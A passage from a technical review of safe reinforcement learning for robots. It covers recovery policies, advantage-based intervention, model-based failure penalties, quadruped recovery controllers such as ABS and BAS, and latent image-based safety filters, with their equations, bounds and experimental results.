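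Wang and colleagues prove that if the bonus is large enough, the best single action in a risky state is close to the recovery action. The proof covers only one step. Over a longer run, the robot might stay near an obstacle to keep collecting the bonus, since matching the recovery action earns little elsewhere.

In a simulated navigation task, the bonus had its clearest effect after training, when the researchers switched off the recovery policy. They tested two forms of *f*, averaging over ten runs:

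| Task policy, acting alone | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without recovery | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Trained with overrides | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Overrides and bonus, sigmoid *f* | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Overrides and bonus, Gaussian *f* | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The sigmoid bonus cut violations by almost half and reduced the reward by about 6%. This is good evidence that the task policy had learned some of the recovery behaviour itself. But the experiments did not measure how often the robot got stuck, so they test the remedy for the adversarial phenomenon only indirectly. The bonus also could not replace overrides during training, because without them the task policy became safer only gradually.

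### Removing the override

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, design the whole training process so that the task policy is safe without the override. Their method, SAILR, assigns the reward to the action the task policy proposed and ignores the outcome of the recovery. The recorded run ends with a reward of −1 as soon as the backup policy takes over. In the wall example, moving forward is now worth −1 and moving back is worth 2, so the task policy learns to prefer moving back.

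The recorded run contains no actions by the backup policy, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it without a correction. But the data collected after an override do not help train the task policy. If the first override occurs at step 50 of a 1,000-step run, the algorithm can learn from only the first 50 steps.

SAILR also decides differently when to intervene. It compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of letting the backup policy act, and overrides if

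Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where μ is the backup policy and η a threshold. The difference on the left is called an advantage. If both risks are 0.5, an override would achieve nothing, and the rule lets the proposal through. A rule like Recovery RL's, with a fixed limit of 0.25 on the risk, would override it. If the proposal has a risk of 0.2 and the backup policy 0.01, the fixed limit allows the proposal, while the advantage rule with η = 0.05 overrides it.

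#### How strong the guarantee is

Wagener and colleagues prove that, without the override, the trained policy's discounted chance of failure is at most

Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy at the start of a run. The second depends on the threshold and on σ, which measures how much too low the risk estimate can be at a single step. The last term, ε, is the difference between the trained policy's return and the best possible return in the modified problem with the −1 penalty.

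With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound. A threshold of 0.01 adds 1, which makes the bound useless. The last term, ε, is also hard to keep small. Returns can reach 100 at this discount factor, so keeping ε below 0.05 requires a return within 0.05 of the optimum. The more general form of the theorem divides ε by the size of the penalty. A penalty of 10 would allow ε to be ten times as large, while the bound on the reward lost through overrides would grow by only about 9%. But the larger penalty might make the optimum harder to find.

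The proof also requires every state to have at least one action that does not trigger an override. In a state without one, the task policy cannot avoid the penalty, and the reward it earns on the way there may outweigh the penalty. The advantage rule always leaves such an action, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never worse than the backup policy. A fixed limit on risk, however, can reject every action in a dangerous state.

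In an experiment with HalfCheetah, one part of the robot had to stay within a range of heights. A simple override rule that predicted the height one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the task policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule left no permitted action in some states. Rules that used a dynamics model to predict several steps ahead produced task policies that were safe on their own. A training run without violations is therefore weak evidence that the task policy is safe on its own, since the override may have prevented them all.

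*SafeExplorer* has no comparable guarantee against falls. It does limit the difference between the mixed return and the task policy's own return to

2r_max · β / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the discounted share of time that the task policy alone would spend outside the region. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1%, and the algorithm cannot observe β while the recovery policy is active.

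Tests with the recovery policy switched off give more direct evidence of how well the task policy performs alone. On Ant, SafeExplorer's task policy earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times on average, while PPO earned 299 and fell 939 times. On the Go1, SafeExplorer's task policy earned more than the other methods but less than it had with the recovery policy on. At the end of training, the recovery policy still controlled the Go1 about 5% of the time, and the paper recommends keeping it as a permanent fallback.

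## Penalising failures predicted by a learned model

SAILR needs a backup policy to keep the robot from failing during training. A robot with a learned dynamics model can instead make many of its mistakes in simulated runs, where a fall causes no damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) train a single policy this way. Their method, SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation), penalises every failure the model predicts, and they derive how large the penalty must be. SMBPO has no recovery policy, so the robot always takes the action the task policy proposes.

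### Learning from imagined rollouts

The designer supplies a function that labels each state as a failure or not. They don't have to say which states are irrecoverable, since that would require knowledge of the dynamics. After collecting some first data with a random policy, SMBPO repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs an episode with its current policy and adds it to a store of real data.
2. The algorithm retrains an ensemble of neural networks on all the real data. For a given state and action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, and training makes the observed next states as probable as possible.
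3. The algorithm picks real states at random and starts an imagined rollout of ten steps from each. The current policy chooses the actions, and a randomly chosen network predicts each next state.
4. It updates the policy and an estimate of the return on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps.

Starting rollouts from real states keeps them short, which limits how much the model's errors accumulate. To train on what happens around step 800 of a run, the agent can start from a recorded state at step 800 and use the model to predict ten steps, instead of predicting 810 steps from the beginning.

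*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced the scheme, without safety constraints. It showed that an ensemble with short rollouts was enough to prevent the policy from exploiting the model, that is, from learning actions that score well only because the model is wrong. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the real data both train the model and supply the rollouts' starting states. Rollouts therefore begin in states the model was trained on, but longer ones can drift further from that data.

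### How large the penalty must be

SMBPO treats a failure as an absorbing state, which the robot never leaves and which gives a reward of −C at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −C/(1 − γ), so the algorithm can assign this value to a failure state without simulating further. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the value is −100.

The penalty must outweigh all the reward the robot can collect before it fails. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that an irrecoverable state leads to failure within *H* steps, whatever the robot does. *H* is ten for the earlier cart, which needs ten steps to stop from its top speed of 2 m/s.

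The best possible failing run earns the maximum reward r_max for *H* steps and −C from then on. Its return is

[r_max·(1 − γᴴ) − C·γᴴ] / (1 − γ).

The worst possible run without a failure earns the minimum reward r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The first return is below the second if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106. At C = 0.11, a failing run gains at most 9.6 before the failure and loses at least 9.9 afterwards, so it scores below zero, while every safe run scores at least zero.

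The required penalty grows roughly exponentially with *H*, and much faster when the discount factor is low:

| Steps until failure (*H*) | Minimum *C* at γ = 0.99 | Minimum *C* at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 193 |
| 100 | 1.7 | about 37,600 |
| 200 | 6.5 | about 1.4 billion |

If the robot receives a negative reward at each step, it may even fail on purpose to end the run. *ROSARL* (2023) gives an example in which the best policy enters the failure state to avoid further negative rewards, unless the penalty is large enough. In this case, with rewards between −1 and 0, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the formula requires *C* to exceed 1.11, so that failing is penalised more per step than carrying on.

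In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for deterministic systems in general. If the time to failure has an upper limit, any penalty above some finite threshold makes the optimal policy safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. They warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration in practice.

Massiani and colleagues also point out that in smooth models the time to failure often has no upper limit. Suppose a robot leans slightly beyond the last angle from which it can recover, and the excess doubles at every step even under the strongest correction. An excess of 0.01 degrees takes ten steps to reach 10 degrees, and one of 0.00001 degrees takes 20, so no finite *H* covers all such states. They add that real systems do not behave this way, so a limit can still be a reasonable assumption.

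A penalty is also a poor way to enforce a risk limit above zero. In another example from *Safe Value Functions*, one action earns a reward but leads to failure, the other does neither, and the risk limit allows the first action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the first action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, so optimising does not single out the permitted mix.

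### What the theorem requires of the model

The derivation so far uses the true dynamics. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues consider one that predicts a set of possible next states. They call it calibrated if the set contains the true next state for every state and action. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ of maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ ranges over the predicted set. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the worst of the possible next states counts. If the model is calibrated, this pessimistic value is never above the true one.

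By the theorem, if some action in a state has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe, because *C* is large enough to push the value of every unsafe action below that level. Far from the data, however, a set that is certain to contain the true next state may have to be very large. If the set for every action includes a failure state, no action reaches the required level and the theorem does not apply.

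The neural-network version does not establish calibration. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the ensemble's mean predictions as the set, but a few points in a continuous space will almost never include the exact next state. The algorithm also uses the average over the networks instead of the minimum, because the minimum seemed too cautious and hindered exploration. Suppose four of five networks predict a next state worth 50 and the fifth predicts a fall worth −11. The minimum is −11, but the average is 37.8, so the action still looks attractive.

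The formula for *C* also relies on estimates of *H*, r_min and r_max. The true *H* is unknown, so the researchers tried five and ten steps and chose ten. They take r_min and r_max from the rewards observed so far, so *C* may be too small if the robot has not yet found a larger reward. The theorem also applies to a policy that always picks the best action under exact values, whereas SMBPO learns approximate values and a policy that chooses actions partly at random.

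The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics. An appendix sketches an extension to random dynamics, where even a safe action may fail with probability up to *p*, and an unsafe one fails within *H* steps with probability at least *q*. A larger penalty then lowers the value of both kinds of action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the derivation works only if q·γᴴ is greater than *p*, but the paper also states that *q* cannot exceed *p*, so no penalty satisfies the condition as written.

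### Fewer falls in simulation

In 2021, Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and a humanoid. The robots received reward for moving forward, and an episode ended when a robot fell or, for HalfCheetah, when its head touched the ground. Some of these tasks normally include a constant bonus for every step without a fall. The researchers removed it so that the robots would not learn to stay upright from the reward.

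Over five random seeds per method, SMBPO achieved returns similar to or higher than those of four model-free safe methods, including Recovery RL and SQRL, with far fewer violations during training. The paper reports these results only as curves, without totals. With no penalty (*C* = 0), the same algorithm learned about as quickly but fell more often, which is good evidence that the penalty prevented falls. When the researchers fixed *C* by hand, higher values reduced violations further but slowed learning. SMBPO still had to fall to learn, because its first data came from a random policy.

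The comparison with Recovery RL is less informative. With the settings the researchers chose for it, even a certain violation triggers recovery only one to three steps ahead, depending on the robot. The settings they tried gave a look-ahead of at most four steps, while SMBPO's rollouts covered ten. A robot that has started to fall may need recovery to begin earlier than these settings allowed.

Similar results are also possible without a learned dynamics model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) compared SMBPO with a new model-free method on the same four robots. The new method, which learns to predict the risk of reaching an unsafe state, did better than SMBPO on Hopper and the humanoid and slightly worse on Ant and HalfCheetah. Both did far better than two older penalty-based methods.

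### Later methods that train in imagination

Learned models are still useful because they reduce the number of real interactions needed for training. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains teams of agents under cost limits, mostly inside a learned model. In the median configuration of one set of tests, the stronger model-free method needed 10 to 20 times as many real interactions as this approach.

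*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) replaces the fixed penalty with one that adjusts until the policy's expected cost is close to zero. Its method, SPOWL, also uses the model while the robot acts, planning three steps ahead in latent space and adding learned estimates of the reward and cost that follow. The robot takes the plan's first action only if its estimated reward is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its estimated cost is no higher.

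SPOWL was tested in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots must reach goals and avoid hazards. The table gives the reward and cost per episode after 5 million training steps. SafeDreamer is an earlier safe method with a latent model, and TD-MPC2 is the unconstrained method on which SPOWL builds.

| Task | SPOWL: reward / cost | SafeDreamer: reward / cost | TD-MPC2: reward / cost |
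|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Car, level 1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Four-legged robot, level 1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

In three of these tasks, SPOWL earned most of the reward that an unconstrained agent earned, with a small fraction of that agent's safety cost. SafeDreamer was often safer but learned little. However, it received numerical sensor readings here, whereas its designers had tested it mainly on images.

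SPOWL's improvement over TD-MPC2 was much smaller during training. On the first task, SPOWL's average cost was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over the 5 million steps. TD-MPC2's total was only about four times as high, although its final policy's cost per episode was 35 times as high. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training, before a good policy emerges.

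*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this phase by bringing back a second policy. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from earlier data. During real episodes, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the ensemble's predictions disagree, so uncertainty makes a takeover more likely.

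A rollout simulated with the learned model ends where the cautious policy would take over. Its final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there, so there is no need to choose *C*. If the cautious policy would earn 40 from that point and the task policy can safely earn 60, training favours avoiding the takeover. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings in two tasks, the robot continued to incur high costs.

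The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes a calibrated model and a cautious policy that is safe from the start. As in SMBPO, the practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks, whose calibration is still an assumption.

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a physical remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle collision could stay within the budget, whereas SMBPO would count it as a failure.

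## Recovery policies on quadruped robots

A legged robot can lose its balance at any speed, often within a fraction of a second, so stopping doesn't make it safe the way it does a race car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained four-legged robots directly on hardware, with a second controller to prevent falls. Two years later, Agile But Safe (ABS) learned everything in simulation, including when to switch to recovery, and then ran past obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s.

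### Limits on height and tilt

The task policy of Yang and colleagues sets how often the legs step, how long each foot stays in the air and how the legs are timed relative to each other. In one task it also sets how far apart the feet land. A predictive controller then computes the motor torques from these settings, using a centroidal dynamics model. This model treats the robot as one rigid body moved by the forces at its feet, so it needs only 12 state variables for position, orientation and their rates of change.

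Engineers specify by hand when the recovery policy takes over. On the Unitree A1, a commercial robot weighing 12.7 kg, it does so if

- the body is lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m,
- it tilts by more than 0.26 radians (about 15 degrees) forwards, backwards or sideways, or
- it moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

A height below 0.1 m counts as a fall. The researchers first set these limits using a theory of which disturbances a walking robot can correct by taking a step. They then adjusted the limits on the physical robot while a random policy controlled it.

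Before the task policy resumes, the dynamics model predicts the next *w* steps under that policy's actions. If any predicted state is outside the limits, the recovery policy keeps control. This check helps prevent the loop of repeated overrides that Wang and colleagues describe, for example when the recovery policy has only just reduced a tilt from 16 degrees to 14. With *w* = 10, the check covers the next 0.16 s.

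The task policy learns from the actions it proposed, as in Recovery RL, but it loses one point of reward for every step under the recovery policy, which discourages it from proposing actions that lead to an override. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of model errors, but it assumes linear dynamics and covers only how closely the robot follows a target trajectory, not how often it falls.

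### Falls in simulation and on the robot

In simulation, the recovery policy was a neural network trained to stabilise the robot against random pushes. Over four tasks, the method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the baselines, with similar or higher reward. It did worst in pacing, where the legs on each side move together. In that task, 9.5% of training runs ended in a fall, compared with 2.5% in "catwalk", where the robot must keep its left and right feet close together. Yang and colleagues suspect that the recovery policy's different gait caused the extra falls, because switching to it made the pacing robot wobble.

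They varied the look-ahead and the limits in the catwalk task:

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 10 steps, sideways and roll speed limits halved | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking ahead 20 steps reduced falls by 63% and changed the reward by less than the variation between runs. Halving the speed limits, which makes recovery start earlier, prevented fewer falls and reduced the reward by more than half. In this task, prolonging each recovery therefore worked better than starting it sooner.

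On the physical A1, the robot trained for less than an hour per task:

| Task | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than normal |
| Balance on two legs | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps, compared with two before |

The paper's abstract gives the total as 115 minutes, although these times add up to 102. The first two policies started from scratch, and the third had already trained in simulation. In the efficient-gait task, the recovery policy's share of the steps dropped from 20% to almost zero, which is good evidence that the task policy had learned to stay within the limits. In the two-leg task, the share dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the low number of falls there is mostly due to the recovery policy.

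The look-ahead required too much computation to run on the robot, so each recovery lasted a fixed one second. The researchers also replaced the learned recovery policy with a hand-designed backup policy, a predictive controller whose parameters they had tuned in simulation. The backup policy worked better on the robot than the learned one, possibly because it had fewer parameters that could fit the simulator's errors. The hardware results support the hand-set limits and the backup policy, but they don't test using the dynamics model to decide when to return control.

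The hardware comparison with other methods is limited because most of them could not complete ten runs without a fall. Recovery RL did not fall during its first ten catwalk runs, but its recovery policy was active in 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method. Recovery RL's critic, which was trained in simulation on a policy that sought out failures, overestimated the risk on the robot.

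### Reach-avoid values

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a robot to run to a goal several metres away without touching obstacles. Its task policy, called the agile policy, controls the joints directly. The policy earns reward for speed and for reaching the goal, and loses 100 points for a collision. It learns from these rewards to avoid most obstacles, but not all.

A second network predicts whether the agile policy will succeed from the current state. Its output is a reach-avoid value, which extends the value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability by adding a goal. Here a negative value is good:

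V(s) = max( ζ(s), min( l(s), V(s′) ) ).

The state *s′* follows *s* under the agile policy. The failure function ζ is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, and *l* is positive until the robot is within 0.5 m of the goal.

A positive value can predict a collision or just a failure to reach the goal. At 1.5 m, 1 m and 0.25 m from the goal, the function that He and colleagues use for *l* equals 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6. If the robot passes through all three points without a collision, the value at the last point is −0.6, and the recursion carries it back to the first. If the robot hits an obstacle at 1 m, the value there is 1, and the value at 1.5 m is min(0.8, 1) = 0.8. If the robot gets stuck at 1 m until time runs out, the value is 0.6 at both 1 m and 1.5 m.

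He and colleagues recorded 200,000 simulated runs of the finished agile policy and trained the network to satisfy a slightly discounted version of this equation. Because the policy was fixed, they did not have to search for the best action in every state, as they would in a general reachability computation. The network's inputs are the body's velocity, the goal's position and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays in front of the robot. On the physical robot, another network estimates these distances from a depth camera.

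Because ζ jumped from −1 to 1 at a collision, the network missed dangers at the sides of obstacles. The researchers therefore made ζ rise gradually over the last ten steps before each collision, which reduced the full system's collision rate in simulation from 14.7% to 5.7%.

Since the value describes what happens under the agile policy, a positive value doesn't mean that the recovery policy can still help. If the agile policy is about to run the robot into a wall at 3 m/s, the value will be positive both 2 m and 10 cm from the wall, but the robot can only stop in the first case. The method therefore depends on the value becoming positive early enough. A reach-avoid value also covers only the time until the robot reaches its target. In the gap-jumping task of *Winning a Won Game*, a filter based on such values often got the robot across, but left it at risk of failing as it landed or regained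 its balance. The filter proposed in that paper also requires the robot to remain safe after it reaches the target.

### Recovery by velocity command

The recovery policy takes over when the value rises to −0.05 or higher. It receives no information about obstacles and only has to reach the commanded forward, sideways and turning velocities as fast as possible. It may put the robot's knees on the ground to brake harder.

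The recovery policy chooses a velocity command by searching with the reach-avoid network. It replaces the current velocity in the network's input with a candidate velocity and leaves the goal and the ray distances unchanged. Among the candidates with a value below −0.05, it uses gradient descent to look for the one that would bring the robot closest to the goal in the next 0.05 s. This takes at most five steps, which is fast enough to run on the robot. The recovery policy can thus steer the robot around an obstacle towards the goal, instead of only stopping it.

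The search assumes that the robot reaches the new velocity almost immediately, and the network scores that velocity at the robot's current position. But a robot that slows from 3 to 1 m/s at 10 m/s² takes 0.2 s and travels 0.4 m in that time. A command can therefore look safe even though the robot will hit the obstacle before it has slowed down.

### Speed, collisions and timeouts

The main simulated test placed eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m area, a much higher density than in most of the training. He et al. compared ABS with the agile policy alone and with a single policy trained with a constraint on collisions. The table shows averages over three trained policies per method, each tested in 10,000 runs.

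| Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Constrained policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

Switching to the recovery policy cut collisions by about three quarters and speed by 13%. But the success rate rose by only 1.8 percentage points, while timeouts rose by 14.2 points. Thus, in most of the runs where recovery prevented a collision, the robot timed out before reaching the goal. He et al. explain that dense obstacles can form dead ends, and suggest adding memory or a hint about the overall route.

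The exact switching threshold mattered little, with the collision rate staying between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds between −0.001 and −0.1. Recovery also reduced the constrained policy's collision rate from 9.1% to 2.8%, although its success rate dropped to 70.5%.

On a physical Unitree Go1, ABS succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. The agile policy alone was faster but collided more often, and the constrained policy was slower and less safe than ABS. The only ABS collision in the corridor happened because the vision network missed an object in the poor light. Even ten successes in ten independent runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, so the large simulated test is better evidence of how often recovery fails.

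### When the robot differs from the simulator

A recovery policy designed from physics needs a model of how the robot balances and someone to tune it. Yang and colleagues could correct errors in their switching limits on the robot, but the limits cover only balance and would not stop the robot from walking into a wall. ABS learns to avoid obstacles without hand-made rules for when to switch, but it needs a simulator accurate enough for both policies and for the value network, which has to predict the agile policy's failures on the real robot.

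He and colleagues varied the simulated physics during training, including floor friction and the robot's mass, to prepare for differences between simulation and the real world. They also added random motor torques, because without them the physical robot hit its head on the ground while running. This variation makes the policies more robust, but the value network still doesn't receive the current friction or payload as an input.

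Friction affects how early recovery must begin. A robot that brakes by sliding needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is 9.8 m/s². From 3 m/s, this is 0.57 m at μ = 0.8 and 2.3 m at μ = 0.2. The network has the same inputs on both floors, so it triggers recovery at the same distance. Recovery therefore starts too late if the real floor has less grip than the simulated one, and interrupts safe runs if it has more. Fixed tilt limits have a similar weakness when someone loads the robot after the limits have been tuned.

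*Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BAS, a successor to ABS that adjusts the boundary. BAS estimates the payload, the shift in the centre of mass and the friction from the last 50 readings of the robot's own motion. The agile policy and the value network both receive these estimates. With a heavier payload, the network predicts danger farther from an obstacle, so recovery begins earlier. The recovery policy trains on a wide range of conditions instead of using the estimates.

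On a physical Go1, a trial counted as a success if the robot ran to a goal and back without a collision:

| Condition | BAS | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 5 kg payload | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Wet grass slope | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Very slippery floor | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In total, ABS failed in 21 of 32 trials and BAS in 6, so BAS failed 3.5 times less often. The abstract describes the collision rate as "2.36 times lower", but 2.36 is the ratio of the success rates.

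The difference is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of trials, but a misplaced boundary explains only part of it. With the 5 kg payload, ABS could not even turn 90 degrees, so its agile policy had failed too. He and colleagues had shown ABS carrying 12 kg, but carrying a load is easier than swerving with it. BAS also trained with added masses of up to 12 kg, compared with 1.5 kg in the original ABS, which may account for some of its advantage.

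BAS depends heavily on its estimates. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with random values, every simulated run ended in a collision. The switching also made the estimates less accurate, because the estimator had learned only from runs of the agile policy. Further training on runs that included recoveries reduced the collision rate from 3.1% to 1.1%.

Moving obstacles remain difficult for both systems because their value networks learned from static ones. He and colleagues note that ABS may collide with anything that moves faster than the robot can under its recovery policy. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several successive laser scans to predict which velocities will be safe as the obstacles move. In simulated crowds, the robot reached its goal more often with this method than with any other in the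 comparison.

Other recent systems do not switch to a recovery policy. *REASAN* (2025) trains a separate shielding network and tests it on a physical robot. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) argue that standard recovery policies reduce performance too much and that learned switching is unreliable in situations unlike its training data. Their filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model and searches for safer footholds if it predicts a collision. They tested it in simulation and on a physical robot, but the filter needs the shape and position of every obstacle in advance.

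## Safety filters built on learned image-based world models

Some failures are easy to recognise in a camera image, but an engineer cannot describe them to a safety filter as an obstacle with a shape and position. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, whether they spill depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets lie inside it and where the fingers grip it. A bag held near its opening stays upright and one held by a bottom corner empties, even with the gripper in the same place, so a constraint on the gripper's position cannot distinguish the two cases. A better constraint would need measurements of the bag and a model of how thin plastic and loose sweets move.

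In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use labelled images to define failure and compute the safe set inside a latent world model. They call the result a latent safety filter.

### From video to an override

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers record camera images and robot actions, and label each moment as a failure or not. The recordings include successes, random movements and deliberate failures. For the bag, they used 1,300 trajectories, about 80% of them random.
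2. They train a latent world model on the recordings. Its encoder turns each image into a latent state *z*.
3. A classifier learns from the labels to give each latent state a number l(z), which is negative for failures.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm practises in imagined rollouts. It learns a value V(z) and a recovery policy from the discounted recursion of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with l(z) as the safety margin.
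5. On the robot, the model predicts the latent state z′ that would follow the task policy's action. If V(z′) is at or below a small threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The value V(z) gives an earlier warning than the classifier l(z). If a bag is already slipping and no action can save it, V(z) is negative while l(z) is still positive.

Unlike the quadrotor's safe set, this one is computed without a worst-case disturbance, so the value depends on the world model predicting correctly.

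The filter also protects only against the failure labeled in its training data. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this restriction by letting the user specify a failure with an image at run time. It counts a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image's latent state exceeds a calibrated threshold.

### A car with a known solution, and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its state has three variables (two for position and one for heading), so a grid can provide the exact safe set for comparison. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classification, to measure agreement with this set. The latent filter scored 0.984, and a learned filter with access to the car's true state scored 0.987.

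Starting from 250 test states, the latent filter's recovery policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, compared with 246 for the filter with the true state. Working from images therefore raised the number of failures from 4 to 10. In a harder simulated task, where an arm had to handle blocks without toppling them, the latent filter reduced violations from 36% to 20%.

The physical test used a Franka Research 3 arm and an open bag of Skittles. The task policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, so the test shows an improvement but doesn't establish how safe the robot is.

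Nakamura and colleagues state that the method has no formal assurances. It failed with bags of M&Ms, which moved differently from anything in the training data. It could also fail when the cameras did not show the bag's opening. Later work has studied both problems.

### When the model imagines a way out

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use the simulated car to demonstrate the first problem. They trained a world model on recordings in which the car never entered a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map.

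The model had learned to produce latent states like those in its data, and the data contained no car in that region. Its prediction therefore resembled the training data even though the action did not. The reachability recursion makes this error worse because it always picks the action with the best predicted outcome. If the model correctly predicts a crash for nine actions but wrongly predicts a jump to safety for the tenth, the recursion uses the tenth action's value, and the recovery policy learns to choose that action.

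Their extended filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks that also predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. Seo and colleagues measure how much the networks disagree by taking the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined predictions and subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions. They use this difference as an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

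In the earlier cart example, two networks predict a position of 0.6 m and three predict 1.0 m. If each network gives a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the measure is about 0.65. If each gives a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the measure drops to about 0.07 because the predictions overlap almost entirely. The variance of the five means is the same in both cases.

If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the step as a failure. The safety margin becomes

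min( l(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where the positive constant κ scales the penalty. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.6, an imagined jump to a state with l(z) = 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.9 gets a margin of −0.3. The recursion carries this number back to earlier states, so the recovery policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as it avoids crashes.

As with Recovery RL's critic, the discount factor γ affects how early the warning comes. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on, the value *k* steps before the failure is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.85, this value is negative only within four steps of the failure. With γ = 0.9999, it is negative within almost 7,000 steps. In the manipulation tasks, Seo and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

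If even the recovery policy's action has a disagreement above ε, the robot halts and should ask a person for help.

### What the conformal threshold covers

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to choose a limit with a known error rate. For the block-pulling game Jenga, they held out 30 trajectories and found the 90th percentile of disagreement across the steps of each one. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values, since 0.9 × 31 rounds up to 28.

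If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, there is at least a 90% probability that disagreement is no higher than ε on at least 90% of its steps. This holds regardless of the distribution or how well the ensemble works. It limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, although a 100-step trajectory could still contain ten.

The conformal guarantee does not limit how often an unfamiliar step goes unnoticed. Such a limit would require examples of unfamiliar steps, which are missing from the data by definition. In one test with the car, raising the threshold ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the filter labelled as safe from 5% to 56%. The guarantee would still hold at the higher threshold, because even fewer familiar steps exceed it.

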